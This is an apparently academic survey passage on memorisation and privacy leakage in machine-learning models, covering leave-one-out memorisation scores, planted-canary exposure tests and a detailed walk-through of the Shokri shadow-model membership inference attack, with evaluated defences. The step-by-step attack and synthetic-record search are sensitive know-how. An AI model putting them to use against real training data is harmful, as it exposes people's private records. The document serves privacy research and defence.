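
### What memorised examples contribute

Memorised images contribute more to test accuracy than the average image, even though some have wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images that scored at least 0.3 for memorisation and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. This is probably because most randomly chosen images are easy ones, which add little to what the network can learn from the rest.

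The team used the same networks to find which test images benefited. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated how much more often networks labelled the test image correctly when that training image was in their training data. They kept pairs from the same class in which this influence was at least 0.15 and the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an influence that large.

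On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. Some of the benefit from these training images is an artefact, because influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs. These results support Feldman's theory, proved for a simplified model of data, that memorising rare examples can be necessary for high accuracy.

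Memorisation does not always help. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the random-label test to networks that learn true labels. They also gave every training image a random label and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's internal features, without letting this training affect the rest of the network. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so it relied on features the network had developed during training.

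The features therefore distinguished many individual images. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than a leave-one-out score, because a network could represent a photograph distinctively and still label it correctly without having trained on it. Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, until the layer's accuracy fell to chance. The ImageNet network's test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but a different network became less accurate on CIFAR-100. Whether suppressing this kind of memorisation reduces accuracy appears to depend on the dataset and the training set-up.

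Feldman and Zhang also found that most memorisation happens in the layers before the last one. To save computing time, they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect. For the same reason, retraining only the last layer would be a poor way to remove someone's data from a model.

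### Newer models and the problem of near-duplicates

*Captured by Captions* (2025) extended a version of the leave-one-out idea beyond classifiers to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The most memorised examples tended to be difficult images or to have imprecise or incorrect captions. Memorisation was slightly higher in the larger of two models, averaging 0.457 against 0.438 on the study's own scale.

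Experiments on language models usually measure the loss on a text, or the probability that the model assigns to it, instead of the share of correct answers. *TRAP* (2026) uses only two models. It splits the training data randomly in half and trains one model on each half, so exactly one of them has trained on any given text. The difference between the two models on a text is, on average, a correct estimate of the effect of training on it, but it is only one noisy measurement because the models also differ in everything else they trained on.

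Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They further trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Most records were unique, but 100 questions appeared five times each, once with the true answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced.

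| Measure | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the record on its own loss | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

The near-duplicated records had leave-one-out scores about a third as high, yet the models reproduced their answers about five times as closely. When one copy is missing, the model still learns almost the same text from the others, so the missing copy seems unimportant. Meeus and colleagues saw the same effect in CIFAR-10, where one image and its near-duplicate each had an influence of 0.668 on the network's answer. If a hospital holds five similar scans of a patient, each could have a low score even though the model has memorised what they have in common.

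The score also describes a training procedure, not a particular model. If the bobsled photograph scores 0.65 and a released network labels it correctly, the score does not show whether that network would have done so without training on the photograph. Networks fit nearly all of their training images, so the probability of labelling an example correctly after training on it is usually close to 1. As Feldman and Zhang point out, the score is then roughly one minus the accuracy on that example when it is left out of training. In practice, the score mostly measures how hard a label is to predict from the rest of the data.

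### Planting a secret

A canary is an artificial record that a researcher adds to the training data to test whether the model memorises it. The record contains a randomly chosen secret, such as a number, which the model cannot work out from the rest of the data. If the trained model consistently favours the planted number over other numbers of the same form, it must have memorised the planted one. The other numbers provide the comparison, so one training run can be enough.

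Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. In their opening example, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to about 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small language model on this text to predict one character at a time. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first three digits, its most likely continuation was the rest of the number.

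To measure weaker memorisation, they listed every possible secret in order of the probability that the model assigned to it. A canary's exposure depends on its rank in this list:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1), or about 13.3 bits. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Without memorisation, the planted code is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, and the median exposure is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

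High exposure does not mean that the model will produce the secret unprompted. In one test, the planted number 281265017 ranked first among a billion nine-digit numbers, although the model's most likely first digit was 0. A user accepting the likeliest digit each time would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that explores many continuations at once. For secrets with about a billion possible values, it always recovered the canary when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The true maximum is about 30, but the team often estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample of the possible secrets, and such estimates can exceed the maximum.)

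### Memorisation during ordinary training

Memorisation began early in training. In a test on a tenth of the news text, a canary that appeared once in the data had an exposure of 3 after one pass and 8 after three. The exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then drifted and sometimes fell until the next pass.

Carlini and colleagues then trained on only 5% of the text, so that the model would eventually train for too long. Its test loss was lowest after ten passes through the data and then rose. Exposure also peaked after ten passes and was slightly lower after 40. Stopping training when test loss was lowest would therefore have left the canary fully memorised.

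The experiments show that memorisation does not require what the team called overtraining, the stage at which further training makes a model worse on new text. They do not show that memorisation happens without any generalisation gap. A model can do better on its training data than on new data before overtraining begins, and this already counts as overfitting in the sense used here.

The amount of memorisation varied widely between systems. An English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary that appeared four times. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the next words of an email, was trained on billions of word sequences. It did not measurably memorise canaries inserted once in a billion sequences, and even 10,000 insertions raised exposure only to about 10, too low for the search program to recover the canaries.

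Carlini and colleagues also tested real secrets, using emails that US regulators had released while investigating the energy company Enron. They trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. The search program recovered three of the ten numbers tested. The sample is small, but it shows that models can memorise real secrets as well as planted ones.

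### Which remedies worked

Most standard remedies failed to prevent memorisation. Weight decay reduced overtraining but didn't change the canary's exposure, and dropout had no statistically significant effect on exposure. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 left the canary recoverable, even though the resulting model was too small to hold a complete copy of the training text. Removing secrets before training helps when a filter recognises them, but the team's automatic filter missed some.

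Only training with differential privacy prevented recovery. Its guarantee is stronger when a number called epsilon (ε) is smaller. Carlini and colleagues used a variant of DP-SGD and planted one canary in the full news dataset.

| Training method | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Differentially private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
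| Differentially private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Differentially private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Differentially private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Exposure fell to 2.8 even with an ε of a billion, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Limiting each example's effect and adding a little noise was apparently enough to prevent this model from memorising this canary. The result does not show that equally weak settings would protect other records or withstand better attacks. A small ε does provide that assurance, but here it raised the test loss considerably. Private training was also 10 to 100 times slower in the team's implementation.

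### Canaries in larger language models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other material into this text. They randomly chose how many times each insertion would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so the ones that never appeared served as a control group. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

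A text repeated the same number of times left a weaker trace in a larger training set, which fits the low exposures in Smart Compose. The larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions. On three of the test sets, models trained on 100 billion tokens did measurably better on questions that had appeared just once. When a biography had appeared 16 times, an attacker who knew the rest of it could use the larger of these models to pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy. The attacker succeeded much less often when they knew only the person's name.

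Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the final model had forgotten them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than texts spread throughout training. The team recommended placing sensitive data early in training.

That advice may not carry over to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a narrower task. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters to classify banking queries. They planted four-digit codes, each appearing eight times, and varied both when the codes appeared and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

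| Learning rate | Median exposure, first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling towards the end | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, codes seen late in training left the strongest trace, as in *Hubble*. With a falling rate, they left the weakest, probably because the parameters were barely changing by then.

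Whether the code appeared in the model's input had the largest effect. In some runs, the customer's query contained the code and the model had to repeat it in its answer. In others, the code was blanked out of the query, so the model could answer correctly only if it had memorised the code. Median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 within 16 appearances when the code was hidden, but was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when it was visible. The model trained on visible codes had learned to copy them from the query, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it copied the new one every time.

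Canaries also affected one another. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared that often, but reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found little interference between their insertions when they trained separate models on copyright, privacy and test-question material. The results may differ because the OpenAI canaries all shared one format, so learning some could have helped the model learn others.

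A canary's exposure therefore depends on choices made by whoever plants it, and a low reading is weak evidence that real records are safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues state that their measurements do not directly calibrate the risk of extracting natural private records. A random code is easy to score because the researcher knows its format and every alternative, but there is no complete list of alternatives to a sentence about someone's illness. Canary tests and leave-one-out measurements also require control over the training data, which an outsider does not usually have.

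## The shadow-model attack of Shokri et al.

Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that an outsider can carry out by sending a record to a finished model and reading the answer. It exploits the tendency of classifiers to be more confident about records they trained on. Deciding how much confidence is suspicious is hard because the normal level varies between records. The clinic's network might give a confidence of 0.95 for a textbook mole it never trained on, but the same confidence would be surprising for an odd-looking melanoma it never trained on. The attacker therefore trains imitations of the target model, called shadow models. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, and can use these models to learn how a model's answers differ between members and non-members.

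### What the attacker starts with

The attacker has one complete record and its true label. They also have black-box access to the target model, which here means they can submit any input and read the full vector of confidence values. They know the format of the inputs and outputs, but not the model's parameters.

An attacker must also be able to train models in roughly the way the owner did. This is easy if they know the algorithm and the network's architecture. Shokri and colleagues pointed out another way, for models trained through "machine learning as a service". By 2016 a company could upload a dataset to Google or Amazon, pay for a classifier, and query it through an interface. Customers could not download the model, and Google did not disclose which algorithm it used. But an attacker could open an account with the same service and have it train shadow models by the same hidden procedure.

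### The attack in six steps

1. Collect records in the same format as the target's training data, from a similar population.
2. Train several shadow models on these records, and hold out as many records as each one trains on.
3. Query each shadow model with every record in its own training set and every record in its held-out set.
4. Label each resulting vector of confidence values "in" if the shadow model trained on the record, and "out" if it did not.
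5. Sort the labelled vectors by the true class of the record, and train one attack model per class. An attack model is a small classifier that takes a vector of confidence values and returns the probability that the record was a member.
6. Query the target model with the record in question, and pass the answer to the attack model for the record's true class.

These steps turn membership inference into ordinary classification, with as many labelled examples as the attacker wants. In their tests on shopping records, Shokri et al. trained 20 shadow models, each with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. This produced 400,000 labelled vectors, or about 4,000 for each of 100 classes. The attack uses a separate model for each class because typical confidence varies between classes. A network may classify nearly all moles with high confidence and most eczema with low confidence, whether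 or not it trained on them.

The method assumes that models trained in the same way on similar data behave alike, so the patterns that identify a shadow model's training records also identify the target's. Shokri et al. tested this assumption experimentally but did not try to prove it. The shadow models shared no training records with the target, which is the hardest case for the attacker.

Suppose a supermarket chain has trained a model on 10,000 customers' purchase histories to sort shoppers into 100 styles. An attacker knows that a customer called Anna belongs to style 42 and has her history, which marks each of 600 products as "bought" or "not bought". For shoppers of style 42, the attacker's shadow models mostly gave that style a confidence above 0.9 when the shopper's history was in their training data, and gave it anything from 0.2 to 0.9 when it was not. The attacker submits Anna's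 history to the target model, which returns 100 confidences, including 0.96 for style 42. The attack model for style 42 turns all 100 into a membership probability of, say, 0.93. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the attacker concludes that Anna's history was in the training data. If the target had returned 0.55 for style 42 and 0.30 for a neighbouring style, the attack model might have put the probability at 0.10.

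### Data for the shadow models

The simplest source of shadow data is a separate sample of real records from the same population, and most of the experiments used one. Hu, Salcic and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) and found that most later attacks also assume the attacker has such data. Shokri and colleagues also tried three substitutes for cases where the attacker has no such data.

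An attacker may have data that only resembles the target's, such as records from a different region or an earlier year. Shokri et al. simulated this by altering 10% or 20% of the entries in real records before training the shadow models.

Alternatively, the attacker may know only summary statistics, such as the share of shoppers who buy each product. They can then create artificial shoppers by deciding each purchase independently. If 12% of real shoppers buy nappies, each artificial shopper buys them with probability 0.12. The resulting records have the right averages but lose the connections between products, so an artificial shopper who buys nappies is no more likely than any other to buy baby wipes.

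An attacker with no data at all can use the target model itself to find plausible records. The reasoning is that a record which the model confidently assigns to a class probably resembles the training records in that class. The search is a form of hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. For shopping records it works as follows:

1. Choose a class, and start from a random record in which each product is equally likely to be "bought" or "not bought".
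2. Query the target model. If its confidence in the chosen class is at least as high as the best so far, keep the record. Otherwise, discard it and return to the last record kept.
3. If the model's confidence in a newly kept record is above 0.2 and the chosen class ranks first, add the record to the synthetic dataset with a probability equal to that confidence, and stop.
4. If the search has not stopped, flip *k* randomly chosen entries in the last record kept, and go back to step 2. The value of *k* starts at 128. After more than ten rejections in a row, halve it, but never go below 4.

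The large early changes let the search try very different records, and the small later changes refine a promising one. If the search runs out of attempts, it produces no record.

The team made 30,000 synthetic records this way, at an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million in total. Google let owners charge others for access to their models, at a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). At that price the synthetic dataset would have cost about $2,340, which is affordable, though an owner might notice millions of strange queries. An attacker who has noisy data or summary statistics needs to query the target only once for each record they want to test.

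The search selects synthetic records that the target classifies with high confidence, and the attacker splits these between the shadow models' training sets and their held-out sets. Because the target's confidence is similar for both groups, the attack model can't rely on that confidence alone. It has to learn how a shadow model's outputs on its training records differ from its outputs on held-out records.

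The search has to find convincing records by chance. Shokri and colleagues warned that it might not work for high-resolution images, because almost every random change to a photograph produces noise. In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem, Zhang and colleagues judged it efficient enough only for records made up of yes/no entries.

### The models under attack

The team attacked classifiers from two commercial services, Google Prediction API and Amazon Machine Learning (Amazon ML), as well as neural networks that it trained on its own computers.

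| Dataset | Content of a record | Classes | Target's training records | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 census attributes, such as age and occupation | 2 | 10,000 | 20 |
| MNIST | Image of a handwritten digit | 10 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Purchases | 600 products, bought or not | 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Locations | 446 areas and types of place in Bangkok, visited or not | 30 | 1,200 or 1,600 (the paper gives both) | 60 |
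| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 yes/no entries on diagnoses, injuries, procedures and the patient | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photograph | 10 | 2,500 to 15,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photograph | 100 | 4,600 to 29,540 | 100 |

The hospital models predicted a patient's main procedure from the rest of the record. The purchase and location datasets had no natural classes, so the team created them with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records. The team could then divide the same shoppers into two classes or a hundred and compare the results.

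Precision is the share of "member" verdicts that are correct. Each test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5. The table lists the results for Google's models, from least to most exposed.

| Dataset | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 0.6 | 0.503 |
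| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.5 | 0.505 |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 5.6 | 0.517 |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 13.3 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 21.9 | 0.590 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 15.1 | 0.657 |
| Locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 32.7 | 0.678 |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 30.7 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 34.0 | 0.935 |

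The attack failed against the census model and the two-class purchase model, and it was barely better than guessing on handwritten digits. It succeeded against the 100-class purchase model, where it also found 99.4% of the members. For hospital stays, precision varied widely between procedures. It was above 0.7 for half of the 100 procedures and above 0.85 for more than 20.

The attack also worked on the local networks for CIFAR images. As the training set grew, its median precision across classes fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10, and from 1 to 0.97 on CIFAR-100.

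### How much worse the attack gets without real data

Noise in the shadow data reduced the attack's precision only slightly. Against the location model, precision was 0.678 with real shadow data, 0.666 after Shokri et al. altered 10% of the entries, and 0.613 after they altered 20%. The attacker therefore does not need to know the target's population exactly.

Artificial data weakened the attack more. The table gives the results against Google's 100-class purchase model. Overall accuracy is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the precision and the true-positive rate because half of the tested records were members.

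| Shadow data | Precision | True-positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 99.4% | about 96% |
| Built from summary statistics | 0.795 | 99.1% | about 87% |
| Found by querying the target | 0.896 | 52.6% | about 73% |

The attack had higher precision with records found by hill climbing than with those built from summary statistics, but it missed nearly half of the members and had lower overall accuracy. The paper's introduction reports an accuracy of 90% for an attacker with fully synthetic data, but this figure is the precision. Its headline accuracies of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon are likewise median precisions across the classes. An attacker can start without any data, but does less well than the introduction suggests.

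Hill climbing failed mainly in a few rare classes, where the attack's precision fell below 0.1, far worse than guessing. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target model was trained on too few examples of such shoppers to classify them with high confidence, so the search could not produce realistic records for them. This protects rare groups only from an attacker without real data. In general, Shokri and colleagues found the attack more precise for classes with fewer training records.

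### Why some models leak more than others

The attack can succeed only if the target's answers on members differ from its answers on non-members. The team compared how often the model was right for each group, and how uncertain its answers were. It measured uncertainty by the normalised entropy of the confidence values p₁, …, pₙ:

uncertainty = −(1 / log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result is 0 if the model puts all its confidence in one class and 1 if it spreads its confidence evenly. The clinic's vector of (0.07, 0.90, 0.03) has an uncertainty of 0.35, while (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) has an uncertainty of 0.06. The attack did better where members and non-members were easier to tell apart by these two measures.

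A large generalisation gap was the clearest sign that a model was vulnerable. Of the Google models, the three with gaps below six points leaked almost nothing to this attack, and the three on which it was most precise all had gaps above 30 points. Within a model, classes with larger gaps also tended to be more exposed.

The attack also seemed to work better on models with more classes. With two classes, the confidence values are *p* and 1 − *p*, so the attacker learns only one number. With 100 classes, the attacker also sees how the model divides its remaining confidence among the other 99. A model with many classes must also learn finer distinctions between records, and Shokri and colleagues argued that it therefore has to remember more about its training data.

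The purchase experiments cannot separate these explanations. Going from two classes to 100 raised the gap from 1.5 to 34 points and cut the average number of training records per class from 5,000 to 100. The attack's precision rose at every step, but any of the three changes could have been responsible. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 does not isolate the number of classes either. With roughly the same amount of data per class, median precision was 0.78 on CIFAR-10 (250 images per class) and 0.98 on CIFAR-100 (199 images per class), but the CIFAR-100 network was also more overfitted.

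The hospital model is better evidence that the gap alone does not determine how well the attack works. Its gap was smaller than that of the 20-class purchase model (15.1 points against 21.9), yet the attack against it was more precise (0.657 against 0.590). The hospital model had five times as many classes, though it also used a different kind of data. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) examined the effect of such differences on decision trees, a much simpler type of model, trained on seven datasets. Vulnerability depended on both the number of classes and how much the records within a class varied. Attacks became more accurate as the number of classes grew, even when the variation within classes did not increase.

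### Google, Amazon and the role of overfitting

Shokri and colleagues had each service train a model on the same 10,000 shopping records, divided into 100 classes. Google offered no settings to change. Amazon let customers choose the number of passes through the data and the strength of L2 regularisation (weight decay). The team trained one model with Amazon's default of ten passes and another with 100 passes and stronger regularisation.

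| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Median attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 10 passes | 94.1% | 46.8% | 47.3 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, 100 passes | 100% | 50.4% | 49.6 | 0.84 |
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 34.3 | 0.94 |

Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap leaked more. But Google's model leaked the most of the three, even though it had the smallest gap and the best test accuracy. Shokri et al. concluded that overfitting is not the only cause of leakage, and that a model's type and structure also contribute.

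This conclusion holds if overfitting means the gap between training and test accuracy, which does not reflect differences in confidence. Google's model may have been more overfitted than Amazon's when measured by loss, which the paper does not report. The comparison shows that someone choosing between the services could not have judged the risk from accuracy figures alone, but it does not identify which feature of Google's model caused the leak.

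Amazon's service used multinomial logistic regression for problems with more than two classes, according to documentation from its cloud division, AWS (AWS's *Learning Algorithm*). Such a model has no hidden layers. It computes one weighted sum of the inputs for each class and turns the sums into confidence values. The attack's success against it shows that membership can leak from a much simpler model than a neural network.

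Nobody can now repeat the experiment on both original services. Google shut down the Prediction API on 30 April 2018, and Google Cloud scheduled a later service, AI Platform Prediction, to close on 31 January 2025. Amazon ML is available only to existing customers. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, the company no longer updates it and directs developers to the newer SageMaker AI. The figures of 0.94 and 0.74 therefore describe two products in 2016 and do not indicate how today's services would compare.

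### Attempts to reduce the leak

Shokri and colleagues also tested whether an owner could make a model safer without much effort. They used neural networks of their own, trained on the purchase and hospital datasets with 100 classes each. Three of the remedies change only the answers that the model returns:

- **Fewer classes:** the model returns confidence values for only the three most likely classes or the single most likely one. In the strictest version, it returns a label and no confidence value.
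- **Rounding:** the model rounds each confidence value to three decimal places or to one.
- **Higher temperature:** the model flattens its confidence values. A network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class, and normally turns the scores into confidence values in proportion to exp(zᵢ). With a temperature of *t*, it uses exp(zᵢ/t) instead. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 give confidence values of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, and 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 at a temperature of 5. The predicted class stays the same.

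The remaining remedy, L2 regularisation, changes the training by adding a penalty of strength λ. In the table, attack accuracy is the share of all "in" and "out" verdicts that were correct, so 50% is chance.

| Remedy | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Top three classes | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
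| Top class with its confidence | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| Label only | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Three decimal places | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| One decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Temperature 5 | 66% | 88% | 55% | 79% |
| Temperature 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| L2, λ = 0.0001 | 68% | 87% | 56% | 80% |
| L2, λ = 0.0005 | Not tested | Not tested | 57% | 73% |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
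| L2, λ = 0.005 | Not tested | Not tested | 35% | 52% |
| L2, λ = 0.01 | 63% | 53% | Not tested | Not tested |

Hiding or rounding confidence values barely weakened the attack. Most of the useful information was evidently in the model's confidence in its top class, and even one decimal place distinguishes 0.9 from 0.6. Raising the temperature helped slightly more, but it does not remove information, because anyone who knows the temperature *t* can recover the original vector by raising each confidence value to the power of *t* and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

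Returning only a label was the most effective change to the output, but the attack remained well above chance. It could still use the model's mistakes, because members are misclassified less often than non-members and, as Shokri et al. noted, into different wrong classes. Its 66% accuracy on purchases is about what the gap attack would achieve without shadow models, by calling every correctly classified record a member.

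Regularisation worked better, and at moderate strength it also made the model more accurate. With λ at 0.001, test accuracy on purchases rose by six points while attack accuracy fell by 15 points. Up to this strength, the owner does not have to choose between privacy and accuracy, because the same penalty reduces both overfitting and leakage.

An owner who wants to stop the attack almost completely must again choose between privacy and accuracy. On purchases, the strongest penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, but left the model's test accuracy nine points below its best value. On hospital stays, it cut the attack's accuracy to 52% and the model's test accuracy from 55% to 35%. These settings also do not guarantee protection against a better attack. Shokri et al. noted that differential privacy does limit any attack that relies only on the model, though it may significantly reduce accuracy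 when epsilon is small. They did not include differentially private training in these tests.

### How much of the machinery is necessary

The original attack could require a lot of computation, with 100 shadow models and 100 attack models for CIFAR-100. Salem and colleagues tested a simpler version with one shadow model and a single attack model for all classes. They gave the attack model only the three highest confidence values, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, this version had a precision of 95% and a true-positive rate of 95%. When they reran the original design with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, its precision was 95% and its true-positive rate was 94%.

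The shadow model did not need training data similar to the target model's. When Salem and colleagues trained it on messages from internet discussion groups and then attacked the CIFAR-100 image classifier, the attack had a precision of 0.94 and a true-positive rate of 93%. Because the attack model was not trained on an image classifier's outputs, it must have learned a sign of membership that is not specific to images, probably that one confidence value is very high and the others are close to zero.

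That sign was easy to find because the target was a poor model, with a test accuracy of 22%. Adding dropout lowered the attack's precision to 0.61 and its true-positive rate to 60%, while the model's test accuracy fell by only one point. The attack with one shadow model is therefore good evidence that badly overfitted models are easy to attack, but it does not show that one shadow model is enough against a better target. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes shadow models as still widely used, and says that effective attacks typically need many of them, which takes a great deal of computation when the target is large.

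### Limits of the evidence

Half of the records in every test were members, but this is rarely true of the people an attacker might target. If there were ten non-members for every member and the error rates stayed the same, the attack's strongest result, against Google's 100-class purchase model, would fall in precision from 0.935 to about 0.59.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. The original purchase dataset was too small for the test, so they rebuilt it with the 600 most frequently bought products instead of an arbitrary 600, which gave them about 300,000 records. They then attacked a neural network with a test accuracy of 71%, setting the threshold of the shadow-model attack to make its "member" verdicts as reliable as possible. Its precision was 73.4% with equal numbers of members and non-members,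 but 33.1% with ten non-members per member. That is still well above the 9% expected from random guessing, but about two in three "member" verdicts would be wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that a much stronger attack also often gives uncertain verdicts when at most a tenth of the candidates are members.

The hospital experiment is better evidence of leakage than of harm. The attacker must already know a record's 6,170 entries, including the patient's diagnoses. The target model was trained on a random sample of hospital stays, which had many different causes, so learning that a particular stay was in the sample would tell the attacker almost nothing new. Membership would be revealing if the model had been trained only on patients with one disease, as in the paper's motivating example.

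Some of the target models were also much worse than those in ordinary use. Even with the largest training sets, the CIFAR-10 network classified about 60% of test images correctly and the CIFAR-100 network about 20%. Shokri et al. acknowledged that both were heavily overfitted. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues reran the attack with 256 shadow models on networks with test accuracies of about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The attack judged membership correctly 59.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on CIFAR-100. These figures probably overstate its accuracy slightly, because the shadow models' training data partly overlapped with the target's. Carlini and colleagues presented their purchase and hospital results only in an appendix, because they considered both datasets too simple to yield general lessons.

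The original results are also averages over whole classes or datasets, so they don't show whether the attack can identify anyone with near certainty. Shokri and colleagues often reported that the attack found almost every member, but an attack can do this while wrongly labelling many non-members as members. Against the location model, it found 98% of members with a precision of 0.678, so it also flagged about 47% of non-members. When Carlini and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, the attack identified 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100. One reason is that it applies the same standard to every record in a class. A clear photograph of a ship receives high confidence whether or not the network trained on it, so the attack cannot safely label it a member.

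## What can be proved about overfitting, memorisation and leakage

In the shadow-model experiments, the models with the largest generalisation gaps were usually the easiest to attack, but a handful of datasets cannot establish a general rule. Yeom and colleagues proved that if a training procedure overfits, its models leak membership, and a very simple attack can exploit the leak. They also proved that a model can leak without overfitting. Other theorists have proved that on some kinds of data, a model cannot be accurate without memorising its data.

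### The membership game

The proofs use the game from the background section, in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a training record or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker also sees the record's true label. In this game, the membership advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) equals twice the probability of guessing correctly, minus 1. The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right.

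The probability covers every random choice in the game, including the choice of training set, so the advantage describes a training procedure rather than one released model. A fresh record still counts as a non-member if it happens to be in the training set. This rule slightly lowers the best possible score, but it makes the record alone useless for guessing the coin flip.

### Overfitting guarantees some leakage

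Suppose the model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum *B*. The attacker computes the loss on the record in question and answers "non-member" with probability loss/*B*. The advantage of this attack takes four lines to work out:

advantage = Pr["member", given a member] − Pr["member", given a non-member]

= Pr["non-member", given a non-member] − Pr["non-member", given a member]

= (expected loss on a fresh record)/*B* − (expected loss on a training record)/*B*

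= (generalisation gap in loss)/*B*

The first line is the definition of advantage. The second follows because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, and the third describes what the attacker does. The last line follows from the definition of overfitting as the difference between the two expected losses. Any overfitting therefore gives this attacker a positive advantage.

For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *B* is then 1, and the attacker no longer needs to randomise. The attacker answers "member" if the model classifies the record correctly and "non-member" otherwise. This is the gap attack, and its advantage is exactly the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. Against the clinic's network, with a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 85%, the advantage is 0.14.

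An advantage of that size would not help anyone identify a patient. The gap attack would wrongly label 85% of non-members as members, and if there were equal numbers of members and non-members, only 54% of its "member" labels would be right. The theorem proves that information leaks on average, but does not establish whether an attacker can be confident about any particular person.

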